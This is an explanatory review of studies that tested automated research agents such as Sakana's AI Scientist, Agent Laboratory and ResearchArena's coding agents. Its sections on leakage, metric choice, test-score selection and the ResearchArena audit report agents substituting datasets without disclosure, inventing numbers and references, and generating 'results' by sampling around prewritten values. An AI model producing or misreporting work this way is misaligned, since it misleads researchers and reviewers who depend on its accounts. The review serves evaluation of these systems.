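The code of the AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory is public, so outsiders can run the systems on their own tasks and examine every step between the prompt and the finished paper. Two groups did this in 2025. Researchers from Siegen in Germany and from Singapore used version 1 of the AI Scientist much as an ordinary user would. A team at Carnegie Mellon University tested version 2 and Agent Laboratory on a task it invented to expose specific faults.

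### A trial on recommender systems

For *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested version 1 of the AI Scientist in their own field, recommender systems (programs that predict which films or products a person will like). The research topic was how to make these programs use less energy. Baumgart, a third-year computer science student, did all the coding. Installing the AI Scientist took about five hours.

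The team had expected a prompt to be enough, but version 1 also needs a template. Theirs trained a simple algorithm called FunkSVD on MovieLens-100k, a set of 100,000 film ratings. FunkSVD gives each user $u$ and each film $i$ a short list of numbers, $p_u$ and $q_i$, and predicts the user's rating of the film by multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the products:

$$\hat r_{ui}=p_u\cdot q_i$$

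It learns the numbers by stochastic gradient descent, which makes many small corrections, each based on one or a few ratings. The AI Scientist used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o as its language model.

The team supplied two example ideas, and the AI Scientist proposed ten more. It labelled all twelve as novel, although several were well known. One of the ten was micro-batching, which means updating the model after each small group of ratings instead of after every rating. Another was a hybrid form of matrix factorization, the family of methods that FunkSVD belongs to. Both of the team's examples had also been published already, one of them (e-fold cross-validation) by Beel's own group. The team attributes the mislabelling to the system's reliance on keyword searches. In earlier trials, the novelty check had occasionally rejected an idea.

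Five of the twelve ideas, including micro-batching, never produced a result because the AI Scientist could not get its code to run. This 42% failure rate is close to the 49% in the developers' own runs with GPT-4o. Beel and colleagues were more critical of the publicity, which they thought would lead most readers to believe the system was fully functional.

The AI Scientist added little to the template script, which originally had 6,260 characters. In the seven studies that ran, the first round of editing added 529 characters on average, or 8%, and the next four rounds added 118, 83, 66 and 21. The team took this as a sign of limited adaptability. But character counts are a crude measure, because changing a learning rate from 0.005 to 0.002 creates a new experiment without adding any characters.

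### Results that did not support the papers

The AI Scientist's clearest failure was its study of e-fold cross-validation. Ordinary k-fold cross-validation splits a dataset into k parts and trains a model k times, each time holding out a different part for testing. E-fold saves energy by using fewer of these rounds when the results are already reliable. The AI Scientist planned to compare two, three, four and five rounds, but its code always used two. It also never reran the k-fold baseline. Its paper still reported that e-fold performed better, which Beel and colleagues call impossible, because e-fold can only save energy and at best match k-fold's results. The paper also didn't cite the existing work on e-fold cross-validation, which is listed under that exact name on Semantic Scholar.

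Another paper presented an algorithm as energy-efficient. Training time fell from 116 to 115 seconds, but memory use rose. The paper did not discuss the extra memory or whether the one-second difference could be due to chance.

The seven manuscripts looked professional at first glance, but the team found the same kinds of fault in many of them:

- Four contained wrong or invented numbers, including settings and scores that did not match the experiments.
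- Four had structural faults such as missing figures, repeated sections or the placeholder "Conclusions Here".
- The median paper cited five works. Of the 34 citations in all seven papers, only five were to work from 2020 or later.

The AI Scientist's own reviewer rejected all seven generated papers. It criticized their use of a single small dataset, which was fair, though that limit came from the team's template. It missed their worst faults, which were invented numbers, missing sections and flawed experiments. The team also gave it ten human-written papers, including five that conferences had accepted, and it rejected nine of the ten. Rejecting the generated papers was the right decision, but a reviewer that rejects nearly everything would have made it regardless of their quality.

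### Cost and the team's verdict

OpenAI's fees for the main experiments came to $42, or $6 per paper. The team gives a range of $6 to $15 per paper because its experiments were simpler than most and Sakana AI's estimate of $15 seemed realistic for harder ones. People spent about 15 hours writing the template and 10 hours on ideas and checking, or roughly 3.5 hours per paper. That average depends on how many papers share a template, since even a single paper would have required the 15 hours of template writing.

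Beel and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would need 10 to 20 hours to write a paper of similar quality to the system's, and an undergraduate 20 to 40. They compare the system's work to that of "an unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline", but they call the system a significant leap forward because automated research had barely existed a few years earlier. They regard its faults as technical problems that later systems will probably overcome. For now, they see little practical value in such tools and advise against publishing papers written entirely by AI.

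*From AutoRecSys to AutoRecLab* (Beel, Gipp and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial as an eye-opener and urges recommender-systems researchers to build their own automated laboratories.

This optimism rests on how fast the field was moving and how cheaply the system finished papers. The trial tested one version with one model, so it could not measure progress. It also gives only a rough idea of how often the faults occur. With 5 failures in 12 attempts, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 72%. The researchers judged the papers knowing that a machine had written them, and without a comparison group of student work.

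*AI Scientist in Practice* (Papoyan, 2025) reports a repeat of the test, done for a course at the University of Siegen with the same version of GPT-4o and the same dataset. The results were similar. Three of eight experiments failed. The AI Scientist labelled four of five ideas as new, although all five were known. The median paper cited four works, and each paper cost about €9. None of the papers included runs with different random seeds, so their small gains could be due to chance. The repeat makes it unlikely that Beel and colleagues simply had bad luck, but it is weak evidence about other topics, templates or models.

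### An invented task with known answers

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) of Carnegie Mellon tested Agent Laboratory and version 2 of the AI Scientist to isolate faults that an ordinary trial might miss. They kept each system's default language models, except that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the code for version 2 because Anthropic had deprecated Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

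Every experiment used a task called Symbolic Pattern Reasoning. Each example is a row of symbols, and each symbol has one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule with several conditions labels a row "accept" if it meets all of them and "reject" otherwise. The conditions can concern how many times a shape appears, the colour at a certain position, whether a count is odd or even, or which of two shapes comes first. For example, a rule might accept a row only if it has exactly three triangles, its fourth symbol is red and its first triangle comes before its first circle. The research system has to design a program that learns the rule from labelled examples.

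A language model may have seen a public benchmark's answers during training, or it may know which datasets are popular and which methods score well on them. Luo and colleagues created their own rules and data for the study, so a system could not score well from memory. Because they knew the correct label of every row, they could corrupt a known share of the labels and work out the highest score an honest experiment should produce.

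### Choosing easy datasets

A researcher can make a method look good by testing it only on easy datasets. To see whether the systems did this, Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them random five-letter names and shuffled their order for each run. Each system had to choose four. It could see the best existing score on each, which was higher for the easier datasets, but had no other information about difficulty. In a second condition, the team removed these scores.

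Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy or hard datasets. It picked the first four on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. Random selection would pick those four once in 4,845 runs on average. Without the scores, Agent Laboratory picked them in 79.6% of runs.

Version 2 behaved differently. The table shows how its choices were spread over five levels of difficulty.

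| Difficulty | Existing scores shown | Existing scores hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 47.1% | 18.0% |
| Moderate | 16.4% | 17.9% |
| Standard | 11.5% | 22.6% |
| Hard | 9.0% | 18.2% |
| Extreme | 15.9% | 23.3% |

The scores clearly led version 2 to favour easy datasets, but it is less clear that the system was trying to look good. It had instructions to beat the existing scores, which is harder when those scores are high. It also had to explain how the datasets suited its algorithm's strengths, which nearly invites a favourable choice. The figures come from research plans that the system never carried out, and only about a third of the 2,000 plans named their datasets. Still, a paper based on such a plan would test its method mostly on easy problems.

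### Leaking test data

Data leakage occurs when information from the test set gets into training, so that the test no longer measures performance on new examples. Luo and colleagues tested for it by flipping a random 20% or 30% of the labels. If 20% of the test labels are wrong, a program that has learned the rule perfectly will agree with only 80% of them. A score well above 80% means that something has gone wrong, possibly because the program had access to the test labels.

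In some runs the team corrupted only the validation and test labels, and in others the training labels too. One Agent Laboratory run is an example of an honest result. With clean training labels and 20% noise in the validation and test labels, its program scored 99.6% in training and 79.8% on the test.

Each system did 20 runs. Agent Laboratory exceeded the maximum score once, reporting 71% when the maximum was 70%. Version 2 exceeded it five times, and three of those runs reported 100%. The team read the code and found no case of either system training on the test data. Instead, the systems had replaced the dataset, in some runs with only part of it and in others with new examples they generated. If the new examples lacked the added noise or followed an easier rule, that would explain the very high scores.

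The papers often did not disclose the substitution. In the Agent Laboratory run that scored 71%, and in another that used made-up data, the logs recorded the change but the finished paper did not mention it. Version 2's papers also sometimes left it out. A reader would think the method had done well on the original task. Undark reported these findings, and Sakana AI did not respond to its requests for comment.

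Finding no leakage in 20 runs is reassuring, but a system could still leak test data in as many as one run in seven. Eight of Agent Laboratory's programs also scored below 57%, barely better than guessing, so they are weak evidence of what a more successful program would have done. Kasirzadeh (2025) said in a December talk, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, that the systems do look at test data during training, but the paper reports no such case.

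### Reporting the flattering metric

A paper can also mislead by leaving out the measure on which its method did badly. Luo and colleagues invented two equally reasonable measures, so that a system would have no good reason to prefer either. Shape-weighted accuracy gives more weight to rows with more kinds of shape:

$$\text{SWA}=\frac{\sum_i s_i c_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the number of different shapes in row $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the program labels the row correctly and 0 if not. Colour-weighted accuracy (CWA) uses the number of different colours instead.

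The team then flipped 30% of the test labels among rows with all four shapes, which lowers SWA more than CWA. In other runs, it did the same for rows with all four colours, which lowers CWA more. A system that hides bad results would report only CWA in the first case and only SWA in the second.

Neither system showed this pattern. When the instructions listed SWA first, Agent Laboratory reported only SWA in all 20 runs, whether or not SWA gave the better result. When they listed CWA first, it reported both measures in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only SWA, which gave the better result, but three runs are too few to be strong evidence.

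Version 2 reported both measures in 22 of its 40 runs and only SWA in two. In the other 16 it reported neither, using alternatives such as the F1 score or the training loss. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse, but they criticise the systems for arbitrary choices. The instructions had asked for "metrics like" the two named ones, so some of the substitutions may have come from interpreting this vague wording loosely.

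### Selecting results after seeing the test

Both systems produce several versions of an experiment and use a language model to choose which to develop or report. Luo and colleagues found that this model can see the test scores. To find out whether the scores affect the choice, the team picked five versions from each of 20 research projects, so that training, validation and test scores all ranked them in the same order. The team then reversed the test scores, giving the version with the best training and validation scores the worst test score, and left everything else unchanged.

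A selector that ignored test scores would make the same choices both times. The table shows what the two systems chose in 200 trials per condition, ten for each project.

| Rank in training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | Version 2, original scores | Version 2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
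| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Version 2 chose the program with the worst validation score and the best test score almost half the time. This is the study's strongest finding, because only the test scores had changed. A careful researcher might also be suspicious of a program that does well in validation and badly on the test, but should then look for a fault rather than report the program with the highest test score.

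### How selection inflates a score

Suppose a system writes 20 programs that are all equally good, each with a true accuracy of 70%. It tests them on 100 rows. By chance, some programs will get 65 right and others 75. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{100}}\approx 4.6\text{ percentage points}$$

The highest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true value. If the system reports only its best program, the accuracy in the paper will be about 78.6%, but the same program will get 70% on new rows.

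The error grows with the number of programs and shrinks as the test set gets larger. This table gives the average inflation in percentage points, again for a true accuracy of 70%. The last row uses 57 programs, the total number of nodes in version 2's published search settings.

| Programs compared | 100 test rows | 1,000 test rows | 10,000 test rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
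| 57 | 10.5 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

Real programs from one search tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation. If their errors had a correlation of 0.75, the inflation would be about half as large.

With the 10,000 test rows that Luo and colleagues supplied, selection would inflate scores by about a point at most. The inflation becomes serious when a system also shrinks the test set without reporting it, as both systems sometimes did. Using 100 rows instead of 10,000 makes the inflation ten times larger.

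Small tests can mislead. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of agents on long research tasks, describes an agent that was choosing training data to make a language model better at following instructions. The model started at 47.3%. One attempt seemed to raise this to 52% on a sample of 50 questions, but the standard error was 7 points. The gain disappeared when the agent switched to the full set of 541 questions.

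### Finding the faults afterwards

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer could detect the four faults. For each fault, they collected 200 projects, half of which had the fault. Where a fault was rare or absent, they added it by hand. To create data leakage, they changed the code so that the training set included the test set, and altered the logs to match. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to check for the fault, giving it either the paper alone or the paper, logs and code.

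| Fault | Accuracy with paper alone | Accuracy with paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the paper alone was almost useless. For leakage this is unsurprising, because the team had planted the fault in the code and logs, and the text probably contained no trace of it. A reviewer faces the same situation when a system makes an error and does not report it. Luo and colleagues therefore want journals and conferences to require logs and code with every paper an automated system produces. Beel and colleagues had also asked for complete research logs.

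However, an accuracy of 74% is too low for an automatic verdict. With logs and code, the model found 78% of the faults but also wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a given fault, fewer than a quarter of the model's warnings would be correct. The model's instructions also named the fault to look for and listed signs of it, an advantage that ordinary reviewers lack.

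### Which findings depend on the model

An invented task is good for establishing causes. Reversing the test scores changed the systems' choices, which a trial like that of Beel and colleagues could not have shown as clearly. But an invented task cannot show how often the faults occur in ordinary research, because a system may be more likely to make up its own data when the data are rows of symbols than when they are photographs or medical records.

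Both studies also tested models that developers have since replaced. Lu and colleagues had moved version 2 to newer models by the time of the *Nature* paper, and *FML-bench* (2026), a comparison of research agents, ran both versions of the AI Scientist with GPT-5.4. Newer models write much better code, so the 42% failure rate is probably out of date.

A better model is less likely to fix selection by test score, because the problem depends on what the scaffold shows the model. The remedy is to hide the test scores until the search is over, as the optional second evaluation in Sakana AI's Agentic Scientist does.

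*One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026), which compares version 2 with a newer system, describes another unreported substitution. A version 2 paper claimed to use two standard programs for simulating particle collisions, but the code had fitted a simple formula to labels it had generated itself.

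## Studies of whether generated ideas are new

In Beel and colleagues' trial, the AI Scientist mistakenly labelled well-known methods such as micro-batching as new. "New" here means absent from earlier work, which a single overlooked paper can disprove. It can also mean that experts find an idea original, which depends on what they have read and how the idea is described. Or it can mean that the idea holds up when someone carries it out, so that the finished study still adds something.

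An idea can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a penalty for giving different predictions on clean and noisy images might impress a reviewer who didn't know it had already been published. A penalty that is new to the literature might still not work. Ding and colleagues found a reported method of verifying novelty for only 38% of the 24 systems in their survey.

### Expert ratings of untested ideas

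Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared a language model's ideas with those of researchers in natural language processing, the study of software that handles human language. All the ideas were about prompting, which means changing a model's instructions instead of training it, so people could later test them without much hardware.

Forty-nine experts each had ten days to write one idea on one of seven topics, such as mathematics or factual accuracy. Each received $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best ideas. The team matched every human idea with a model idea on the same topic. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic and ranked them by comparing pairs. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct. For a third group of ideas, Si picked the best model ideas by hand.

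All the ideas followed one template, and a language model rewrote them in one style to hide whether a person or a model had produced them. In a small test, experts could tell human ideas from model ideas 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Si also checked that the rewriting had kept the content of the human ideas. Seventy-nine experts wrote 298 blind reviews, scoring the ideas from 1 to 10.

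| Average score | Human ideas | Model ideas, ranked by the model | Model ideas, picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The model's ideas scored higher on novelty, and the difference was statistically significant whether the team treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference was not significant in any of the three analyses. The study therefore gives good support to the claim that model ideas are more novel, but not to the claim, often made in summaries of it, that they are less feasible.

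The human ideas were probably not the experts' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The model's entries had ranked above many other candidates. They were also about 30% longer, which may have made them look more developed.

The reviewers also often disagreed. When the team split them into two halves, the halves agreed on whether an idea belonged near the top or the bottom only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some reviewers looked for earlier work, and 80 reviews linked to papers that made an idea less novel. But a typical review took half an hour, so the scores mostly measure how original an idea looked on a fairly quick reading.

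### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the model ideas. The researchers chose their preferred topics, and each then received a randomly assigned idea without being told its source. They had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as datasets and baselines but not the method. Each wrote a short paper, and 58 experts reviewed the papers and code blind.

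| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The model ideas also ended with lower scores on all four, but with only 43 projects the differences are not significant (p = 0.59 for novelty and 0.18 for the overall score). Counting all 181 reviews separately makes the human ideas' lead significant on every measure except novelty, but this overstates the evidence because reviews of the same project are not independent. The study is good evidence that the model ideas lost their advantage, but much weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

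The effectiveness scores had been forecasts, so they could easily fall once there were results. The fall in novelty is more surprising, since running an experiment doesn't change what earlier papers contain. Some of the early novelty scores probably reflected an original-sounding description, and the finished method and code then let reviewers see what each idea involved. The age of the ideas is a poor explanation, because the human ideas were just as old and kept their scores.

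People who worked on model ideas spent less time on them, 94 hours against 113, but reviewers rated the code equally good in both groups and nearly equally faithful to the original idea. In six projects, all based on model ideas, the researchers used cheaper automatic scoring instead of the planned human raters. One of these ideas had been praised for involving native speakers, and a later reviewer criticised the project for lacking human evaluation. Excluding all six projects did not change the main result. Both studies cover only prompting research and ideas from a 2024 model.

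### Experts looking for the source

Reviewers who rate originality may not search hard for earlier versions of an idea. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead gave 13 experts the task of searching for the sources of 50 generated research documents, and told them to presume plagiarism. The experts looked for earlier papers with the same method and graded the overlap.

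In 12 of the documents (24%), the source papers' authors confirmed that the method either matched their earlier work point for point or borrowed a significant part of it. The total rises to 18 (36%) if claims that no source author had verified are included. The documents did not credit the work they resembled.

With only 50 documents, the true share of confirmed cases could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%. Telling experts to presume plagiarism makes them search harder, but it may also make them see copying in a loose resemblance. Checking with the source authors lowered four scores. The study also had no comparison group of human documents, so the 24% is not evidence that models copy more often than people do. Reviewers in the prompting study described some human ideas as small changes to existing techniques, and a determined search would probably have found close matches for some of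 those.

Software did badly at detecting plagiarism. The generated documents had passed the checks built into the systems that produced them. Gupta and Pruthi also ran controlled tests of automated plagiarism detectors, using ideas that a language model had deliberately copied, and concluded that the detectors were inadequate.

The word "plagiarism" is open to dispute because it usually implies that someone took an idea from a source and concealed where it came from. A model might reproduce a paper from its training data, but it might also reach an obvious next step that several people have reached independently, and a matching method alone does not show which happened. Human researchers also miss related work, and reviewers normally respond by asking for a citation.

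*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) proposes the term "automated plagiarism" for misattribution that results from how models generate text, regardless of the user's intent. Northwestern University's *Policing plagiarism of ideas in generative AI assisted research writing* (2026) describes a commentary that instead makes the researcher who uses the tool responsible for attribution. A generated method that matches an earlier one point for point is not new, whether or not anyone calls it plagiarism.

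### Why automated checks miss a renamed idea

A keyword search can miss earlier work that describes the same idea in different words. For example, a model might use the name "prediction harmony loss" for the penalty on inconsistent predictions that researchers usually call "consistency regularization". If it searches for its own phrase, it may find nothing and conclude that the idea is new. Gupta and Pruthi describe a real case in which a generated document reworded existing work using the term "resonance graph". Plagiarism software that matches strings of words has the same weakness.

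A similarity check can recognise some synonyms. It turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts about similar things, and compares two embeddings $u$ and $v$ by the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A single similarity score for a whole proposal combines its topic, motivation and method. Two papers about blurred photographs may score as more similar than two that apply the same penalty, one to photographs and the other to speech. Borrowing one method may hardly affect the score of an otherwise original proposal.

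In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether search methods could find the source of a borrowed idea. They inserted a contribution from a known paper into each of 100 proposals. Embedding similarity ranked the right paper first for 7 proposals. Word matching did so for 74, because the proposals described the borrowed contribution explicitly. For 160 other proposals, based on ICLR papers whose reviewers had named an earlier source, word matching ranked that source first in 26% of cases and embedding similarity in 37%.

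The team then tested complete novelty checks. It disguised 95 papers from ICML 2026 as 380 new proposals, changing the wording and sometimes the motivation and the order of the contributions. Each check received a proposal with a list of up to 20 earlier papers, once with the original paper on the list and once without it. A good check should reject the proposal only when the original is listed. It should also pass 400 generated ideas containing contributions that researchers later published.

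| Novelty check | Disguises rejected, original on the list | Disguises rejected, original removed | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoResearchClaw (word matching) | 85 of 380 | 0 of 380 | 0% |
| Filter from the prompting study | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 380 | 91 | 52% |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 362 | 117 | 39% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 4% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

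AutoResearchClaw and CoI-Agent are other research systems, and ClaimNov is the team's own check. Version 2 of the AI Scientist gives no final verdict on novelty, so the team added one. Every check in the table except AutoResearchClaw's used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge.

Word matching missed 78% of the disguised papers even though the original was on the list. The filter from the prompting study rejected nearly everything, so its rejections are almost no evidence that an idea is unoriginal. Version 1 of the AI Scientist rejected every disguised paper when it had the original for comparison. Its errors in Beel and colleagues' trial may therefore have come largely from failing to find the right papers, although it was also running on GPT-4o, an older model.

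Since the lists were fixed, the test did not measure how well each system searches. The same model also wrote and judged the disguises, which may have affected the results.

Liu and colleagues argue that a novelty check should judge each claim separately, because most good papers combine new contributions with established ones. ClaimNov does this, and it passed 91 of the 100 proposals with one borrowed contribution, while CoI-Agent passed 76. The two systems did not differ significantly on the disguised papers or the later-published ideas once the analysis accounted for related proposals.

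### Newer models

Studies from 2026 offer little evidence that newer models have an advantage over researchers in generating ideas, but they do not repeat the full test in which experts carry out ideas from both models and researchers. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), six models wrote proposals using literature from before 2026. Eleven reviewers scored 96 of these proposals and 96 papers that researchers published in 2026, without knowing which were which.

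On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI proposals averaged 45 for contribution, the measure closest to novelty, and the human papers averaged 54. The gap was larger for expected success, where the proposals averaged 50 and the papers 71. This reverses the AI ideas' early lead in the prompting study, but the human work was much stronger here, because published papers come from projects that people chose to finish, not ideas written within ten days. The blinding was also weak, as reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers.

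None of the six models was among the strongest available, and their scores varied a lot. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 64 for contribution, above the papers' average, but on only 16 proposals. It is still unknown whether the scores of ideas from the best current models would fall as much after 100 hours of work.

Zhong and colleagues also measured how often the models anticipated what researchers would do next. The models identified the same problems as the researchers far more often than the same methods. Reviewers gave proposals that matched no later research the lowest scores for expected success, although such proposals could be ahead of their time. *HindSight* (2026) found that ideas a language model rated as more novel were less likely to match later papers (a correlation of −0.29). This is weak evidence against the ideas, since a very original one may take years to appear elsewhere.

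Two smaller findings are only limited evidence that models' ideas are not new. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), an expert judged none of 30 generated ideas novel, but 25 of them came from pairs that an automated judge had got wrong, so the sample was not typical. *TasteVal* (2026) sorted 540 experiments proposed by 18 models into "tuned", "composed", "modified" and "invented", and classed none as "invented". It classed none of the human experts' submissions as "invented" either, so the tasks may not have called for invention.

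Language models can produce new results in mathematics. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe one from August 2026, when an Anthropic model proved that more than 66% of certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a particular line. The previous best proven figure was about 42%. Novelty is easy to establish when there is a known record to compare against, but most research ideas have none. Gusev and Bernal Neira could not yet say how many of their own agents' results were new.

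## Checks of generated papers against their code and logs

An artifact audit checks whether the numbers in a paper's important claims match the files that the experiments produced. If the files still exist, this is usually much easier to settle than whether an idea is new. The audit can catch faults that readers can't detect from the text alone, such as a table of results from an experiment that never ran.

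### Tracing a claim to its source

Suppose the penalty study reported an accuracy of 81.2% at λ = 0.1, averaged over five seeds. An auditor would look for that number in the results files, then check that the logs contain five training runs, that the configuration sets λ to 0.1, and that the code computes the penalty the paper describes. The auditor would also confirm that each cited paper exists and that its title, authors and year are correct.

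A program can write anything to a results file, so a matching number doesn't prove that the experiment ran. *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce published results, has graders find the command that produced each value and evidence that it really ran, such as a plausible running time and lines in the training log. Graders also search the code for the reported value, in case the program just prints a constant, and check file dates, because a results file older than the run can't have come from that run.

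Checking a generated paper against its code and logs mainly establishes that the paper reports what the code did, so a paper can pass even if its experiment was flawed. For example, the accuracies in the AI Scientist's workshop paper on arithmetic came from real runs, but most of the test questions had also appeared in the training data.

### The ResearchArena audit

Zhang and colleagues audited all 117 papers that Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code had written with ResearchArena, 39 from each agent. The agents' instructions required every number to match the experiment results and every reference to be real. The agents had also reviewed and revised their own work up to three times at each stage.

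In the audit, each of the three agents first reviewed every paper, which produced 351 reviews. The agents could read the code, logs and results but not change them. They had to compare the numbers in the tables with the results files and look up the references online. Two team members then jointly inspected each paper, its artifacts and its reviews. They concentrated on integrity and left novelty to the agents, because judging novelty is partly a matter of taste, unlike checking whether a paper matches its artifacts.

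The table compares the agent reviewers' average scores with those from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which saw only the manuscripts.

| Author of the papers | Manuscript only | With code and logs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 |

The artifacts may not account for the whole drop, because the two columns also come from different reviewers with different instructions. The agent reviewers varied widely in strictness, with average scores of 2.89 from Codex, 3.95 from Claude Code and 5.69 from Kimi Code. If Kimi Code had been the only reviewer, all three groups of papers would have scored higher with artifacts than without them. A cleaner test would have the same reviewer score each paper with and without artifacts, much as Luo and colleagues tested fault detection with and without logs.

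Zhang and colleagues found little sign that agents favoured their own papers. Claude Code and Codex each ranked their own papers first, but Kimi Code also put Claude Code's papers first. Only Codex disagreed with both other reviewers, giving its own papers 3.9 and Claude Code's 2.9. This could reflect bias or a harsher view of the mismatches in Claude Code's papers.

The reviewers' guidelines set the acceptance threshold at 8, and the highest-scoring paper averaged 6. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers reached the standard of a leading conference. The judges were three coding agents and the people who had built ResearchArena, all of whom could tell that agents had written the papers. No conference reviewed the papers blind, so the conclusion is not a measured acceptance rate, though it is believable given the faults the team found.

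### Failure rates

The team's inspection produced the percentages below. The last two rows give averages per paper.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or settings that do not match the artifacts | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Departures from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |
| Experiments planned | 10.6 | 5.7 | 13.2 |
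| Hours for the whole study | 13.0 | 6.8 | 4.1 |

Codex's 5% rate comes from two of 39 papers, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 17%. Even so, the gap between Codex and Kimi Code is too large to be due to chance.

Each of the first two rows groups faults that differ greatly in seriousness. A mismatch can be an invented table, a component described in the paper but missing from the code, or a learning rate that differs from the configuration file. A false reference can be a publication that does not exist or a real one with the wrong authors or other details. Kimi Code's 72% may therefore include papers whose only false references were real publications cited with wrong details.

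An agent departs from its plan when, for example, it never runs a baseline or an ablation that it planned. Kimi Code planned the most experiments and spent the least time. Its total study time came to about 0.3 hours per planned experiment, compared with 1.2 for both Claude Code and Codex. Zhang and colleagues connect Kimi Code's high fabrication rate to this unused time. But this doesn't explain why Claude Code, which spent as long per planned experiment as Codex, had about six times as many papers with mismatches.

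In self-review at the experiment stage, Kimi Code scored its work higher after 91% of revision rounds, with an average gain of 2.2 points, but most of its papers still did not match their artifacts.

### A paper with simulated results

One of Kimi Code's papers, "DU-VPT", is about test-time adaptation, in which an image classifier keeps adjusting itself to the images it receives, for instance as fog sets in. The paper proposes adjusting a small set of extra network inputs, called visual prompts, guided by estimates of the classifier's uncertainty.

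The published results closely match the values in the artifacts, so an audit that only compared numbers might have passed the paper. The trouble was in how the code had obtained those values. It contained benchmark statistics that Kimi Code had written in advance, and it generated the result of each run by sampling around them. In effect, the accuracy of run $s$ was

$$a_s=\mu+\varepsilon_s$$

where $\mu$ is the prewritten value and $\varepsilon_s$ is random noise. No classifier's output entered the calculation. If $\mu$ were 70% and the noise about half a point, three "runs" might give 69.6%, 70.1% and 70.4%, which look just like three training runs with different seeds. Any error bars would then measure only the noise that the program had added.

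The paper also reported how much the classifier forgot as it adapted and how accurately the method identified the type of change in the images. The artifacts contained no code or logs for either analysis.

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer gave the manuscript 4.40, slightly above the average for Kimi Code's papers. The agent reviewers, which could see the code, gave it an average of 2.67. Detecting the fabrication required reading the code, because running it again would have produced similar numbers.

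Reviewers with access to a paper's artifacts may not act on what they contain. A paper by Claude Code on compiler passes, the steps a compiler uses to improve a program, reported tests on 87 benchmarks, but the artifacts supported only 20. The reviewers' guidelines made mismatched numbers grounds for automatic rejection, but the agent reviewers gave this paper an average score of 5.33, and only one of the 117 papers scored higher.

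### Honest reports of small experiments

Codex had by far the fewest mismatches, but Zhang and colleagues labeled 41% of its papers underpowered. They also applied this label to papers that described themselves as pilot studies with limited evidence.

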